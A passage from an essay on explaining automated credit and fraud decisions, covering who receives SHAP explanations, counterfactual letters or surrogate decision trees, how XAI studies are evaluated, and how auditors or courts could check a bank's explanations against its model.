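In the fraud system, few explanations would reach the public. Mestre and colleagues recommend producing SHAP explanations for every payment, mainly for the bank's engineers and regulators. They would give cardholders a counterfactual only if a blocked payment led to a dispute or a review, which they estimate happens with 2 to 5 per cent of blocked payments. But about 29 per cent of the payments that the system flags are legitimate. If the same is true of blocked payments, then of every 100 blocked, about 29 are legitimate, and at most five cardholders get an explanation.

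Auditors, like customers, may get a weaker version of the explanation. Under the same plan, they would receive a weekly decision tree that imitates the model. The tree is rated lower than SHAP for fidelity but higher for compliance, because its rules are easy to audit and trace. As in the bail experiment, a close imitation might leave out race, so an auditor who looked only at the tree could miss the reliance on race they were checking for.

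Evaluation methods can make the problem worse. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies and sets different design goals for different readers. The goals for people with little experience of AI are responsible use, acceptance and usability, while those for people who use machine learning in their work concern how well the system and its users perform. The review builds on an earlier classification that uses measures of fidelity for experts, but measures of satisfaction and trust for novices.

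Mangold and colleagues argue that experts have feelings too, so researchers should also measure their satisfaction and trust. It is at least as important not to judge explanations for lay readers by their reactions alone. If a bank judges its letters to customers only by whether people accept them, a reassuring false letter will score better than an honest one that annoys people.

A layered design does not have to mislead anyone. A three-line letter can be as true as a 40-row table if the bank holds both to the same standard. One way to do that is to produce both from the same calculation, instead of having one team explain the model to engineers and another write a letter meant to please customers.

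An applicant may still not get to see some information. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant can see. A national law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure in every case. Dana may never see the formula, but someone independent of the bank could compare it with her letter.

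Auditors could also make such comparisons routinely by taking a sample of letters and rerunning each application with the changes its letter describes. If Dana's letter says she would have got the loan on £33,000, they can enter that income and see whether the model approves her. A simple comparison would also have exposed the problem in CK's case, where the company sent her a score that suggested very good credit after she was refused a €10 phone contract because of its assessment.
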